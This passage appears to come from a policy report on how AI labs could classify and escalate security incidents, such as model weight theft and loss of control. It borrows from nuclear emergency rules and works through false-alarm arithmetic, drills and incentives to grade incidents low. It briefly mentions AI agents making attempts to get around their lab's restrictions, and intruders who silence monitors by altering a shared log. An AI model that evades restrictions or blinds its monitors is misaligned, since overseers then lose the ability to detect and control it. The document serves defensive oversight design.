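*Judging each incident alone* hides harm that accumulates. At the peak, Grok's users made about 6,700 images an hour, and an assessor who looked at one image would have missed the scale. A thief who takes a small part of a model every night would benefit from the same mistake. The illustrative ladder has this weakness too, which a lab could fix by applying a weekly version of the rule on related incidents for European banks to all incidents at Levels 1 and 2.

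When nobody can test a legal threshold, staff have to guess whether an incident meets it. EU law refers to "serious harm to a person's health", but developers have no agreed way to measure how serious a harm is. California's exact numbers for some catastrophic harms are easier to apply, but they exclude moderate harms. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users.

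Finally, some harms are ongoing, with no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule that triggers escalation whenever such harm is present would always be triggered. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying financial firms, which track fraud losses and escalate when these exceed a set tolerance.

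A lab could do the same for its agents' attempts to get around restrictions. If its controls normally block, say, 200 attempts a day, it might declare Level 1 when the number doubles. But one dangerous attempt could go unnoticed among 200 harmless ones, and a slow increase could come to seem normal. The tolerance should therefore supplement the triggers for single events. Labs also have little data for setting a baseline, and each might choose one that suits it.

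### How many alarms would be false?

Catching more incidents usually means more false alarms. In an invented example, a lab has one real theft attempt a year and 10,000 privileged sessions a day, in which someone uses an account with special permissions. Its alarm catches 99% of real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless sessions.

With 3.65 million sessions a year, the lab gets about 3,650 false alarms, or ten a day. Because real attempts are so rare, the chance that any one alarm is real is only 0.99 ÷ (3,650 + 0.99), or about 1 in 3,700, even though the alarm's accuracy sounds almost perfect.

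If the lab waits for two independent signals, each as accurate as the first, the chance that both wrongly flag the same session is 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million.

| Rule | False alarms a year | Chance of catching a real attempt | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 3,650 | 99% | 1 in 3,700 |
| Two independent signals | About 4 | 98% | 1 in 5 |
| Two related signals | 365 | 98% | 1 in 370 |

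The lab should use both rules, at different levels. One signal is enough for Level 1 if the response is cheap. At $400 per check, as in the earlier example, 3,650 false alarms a year would cost about $1.5 million. If each alarm instead stopped training for six hours, ten alarms a day would leave almost no time to train. Two independent signals could justify a halt, since four unnecessary halts a year would cost about $1 million at the earlier figure of $250,000 each.

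The last row of the table assumes that a tenth of the sessions that wrongly set off the first signal also set off the second, which would give the lab 100 times as many false alarms as it expected. Such overlap could easily happen. An engineer who travels to Singapore, for example, will log in from an unfamiliar place and at an unusual hour, so the two alarms will seem to confirm each other even though they have the same innocent cause.

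Related signals can also fail together during a real theft. If both alarms read the same log, an intruder who alters that log silences both. The 98% in the table would then be unreliable, because thieves look for such weaknesses. A better pair might be a login record and a count of outgoing data from separate equipment.

Radiation monitors in a nuclear plant's containment building can pick up radiation from nearby pipes when nothing has leaked. In 2024 the Nuclear Energy Institute added another condition to some emergency triggers, such as an uncontrolled drop in the level of reactor coolant, to prevent an "unwarranted emergency declaration". Radiation from a pipe does not change the coolant level, so the level is a useful check.

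### What drills and inspections have found

Nuclear plants have the most systematic record of how well people apply emergency rules. The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) describes exercises from 1994 to 1997 in which staff had to classify emergencies, notify the authorities and recommend ways to protect the public. They failed 51 times in about 1,410 attempts, a success rate of 96%.

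That rate probably overstates how well staff perform. The NRC assumed ten attempts per exercise instead of counting them, and it treated each one as a success unless inspectors had reported a problem. The figure also combines all three tasks, so it does not show how often staff chose the wrong emergency class. And people in an exercise expect an emergency, unlike an engineer working on a quiet Saturday.

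The NRC now increases its oversight if a plant's success rate falls below 90%. Plants can improve their scores by holding extra drills, which the agency accepts because practice also improves skill. It worried more that a plant might send the same well-rehearsed team to every exercise, so it also checks that at least 80% of key emergency staff take part in drills. An AI lab should likewise test the people who cover nights and weekends.

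Even good staff can't compensate for a faulty trigger. The NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Reactor Licensees* shows that the agency cited the Farley plant in 2014 over the radiation thresholds for its two most serious emergency classes. At another plant, NRC inspectors found that staff could not confirm how long they needed to obtain or check the earthquake readings their triggers required. The agency had already cited that plant for being unable to classify earthquake emergencies in time. A lab should measure how long its own staff take to find out whether someone opened a weight file.

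Other triggers were too sensitive. In 2024 the Nuclear Energy Institute removed at least seven conditions that had required plants to declare an Unusual Event, the lowest class, because ordinary staff could handle them. The institute represents an industry that benefits from fewer declarations, but the NRC endorsed the change. Plants can call in some emergency staff even for an Unusual Event, so a false alarm there takes more staff time than an analyst's check at a lab.

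Vague wording can lead people to apply escalation rules inconsistently. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a trigger based on whether an attack would probably damage fuel within four hours, the industry objected that two managers with the same facts might reach different answers. The NRC's *HAB Drill Issue Summary*, which covers drills that simulate armed attacks, lists confusion over whether an attacker was "neutralized", "down" or "killed". People at a lab could similarly disagree about whether a model was "contained" if one person meant that it had stopped running and another meant that it had lost internet access.

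Hugging Face and OpenAI both underrated the severity of alerts during the July 2026 breach. But that case became public because it went badly, so it cannot show how often security teams rate severity correctly.

The NRC's *Hostile Action Based Emergency Preparedness (EP) Drills* explains that nuclear plants must hold full-scale exercises with federal, state and local agencies at least every two years, and that the NRC and the federal disaster agency evaluate them. Z.ai says it has held a live drill, but that does not show whether its staff graded the simulated incident correctly.

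A useful exercise on weight theft or loss of control would mix dangerous events with harmless ones, and outsiders would write down the correct level for each beforehand. They would separately count classifications that were late, too low or too high, because faster declarations are no improvement if most of them are wrong. Even a perfect score on one exercise would not prove much. Staff with a true error rate of almost 14% would still have about a 5% chance of classifying 20 independent events correctly. They would need 59 correct answers in a row to show with 95% confidence that their error rate was below 5%.

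### The temptation to grade low

A lab that grades its own incidents has reasons to choose a lower level, because a high level can stop training, delay a product and bring in the government. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers are usually the only ones who can see a danger before it causes harm, but have the least incentive to report it. These incentives can affect the chosen level even if nobody lies. A manager can ask for one more check, or describe a break-in as a test that went wrong. OpenAI's staff may simply have misjudged the danger on 27 June, so their decision that day is not proof of such pressure.

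Performance scores can make the problem worse. The NRC counts a plant's unplanned reactor shutdowns, including manual ones. Some in the industry warned that operators might hesitate to shut down a reactor if doing so would hurt the plant's score. The agency tested a different measure for six months but kept the old one, partly because the replacement would probably have missed some shutdowns. A lab should not treat frequent halts as a sign of poor work, because that would give its staff a reason to avoid them.

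*Outside reviewers* could examine a random sample of closed incidents, including those that staff had graded at Level 1 or dismissed. Experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance among AI security projects. But a reviewer who wants more work from the lab may be reluctant to criticise it, and each reviewer is another person who could leak its secrets. RAND addressed conflicts of interest in that study partly by asking peer reviewers to check whether the method favoured its authors' businesses. A lab's board could choose the reviewers itself and require them to disclose such conflicts. Because the incidents would already be closed, the reviewers could not change the response to them.

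A lab could also assign the grading of incidents to someone who is not responsible for training delays. That person might grade incidents too high, because other people would have to deal with the delays. Regular reviews of both low and high grades would help, provided the lab does not punish honest errors.

Automatic triggers leave less room for pressure during an incident, but managers can still weaken them beforehand by raising a threshold. A lab could require its security chief and someone outside management to approve any change that makes a trigger less sensitive.

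Gomez and colleagues see the developers' position as an argument for mandatory reporting. A legal duty makes it riskier for a lab to stay silent, but officials still depend on the lab to notice and classify the incident. If the duty begins only at Level 3, managers have another reason to classify an incident as Level 2. Regulators could discourage this by inspecting a sample of the lower-level records, as the NRC does with nuclear plants' security logs, though they would need staff who understand a lab's systems.

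Publishing the number of incidents at each level would let outsiders notice a lab that reports suspiciously few. It could also penalize labs with better monitoring, since they find more incidents, and it might show attackers where defences are weak. The NRC keeps its performance scores for plant security from the public for this last reason. A lab could instead give the detailed figures to a regulator and publish only how many incidents an outside reviewer checked and how many of those had been graded wrongly.
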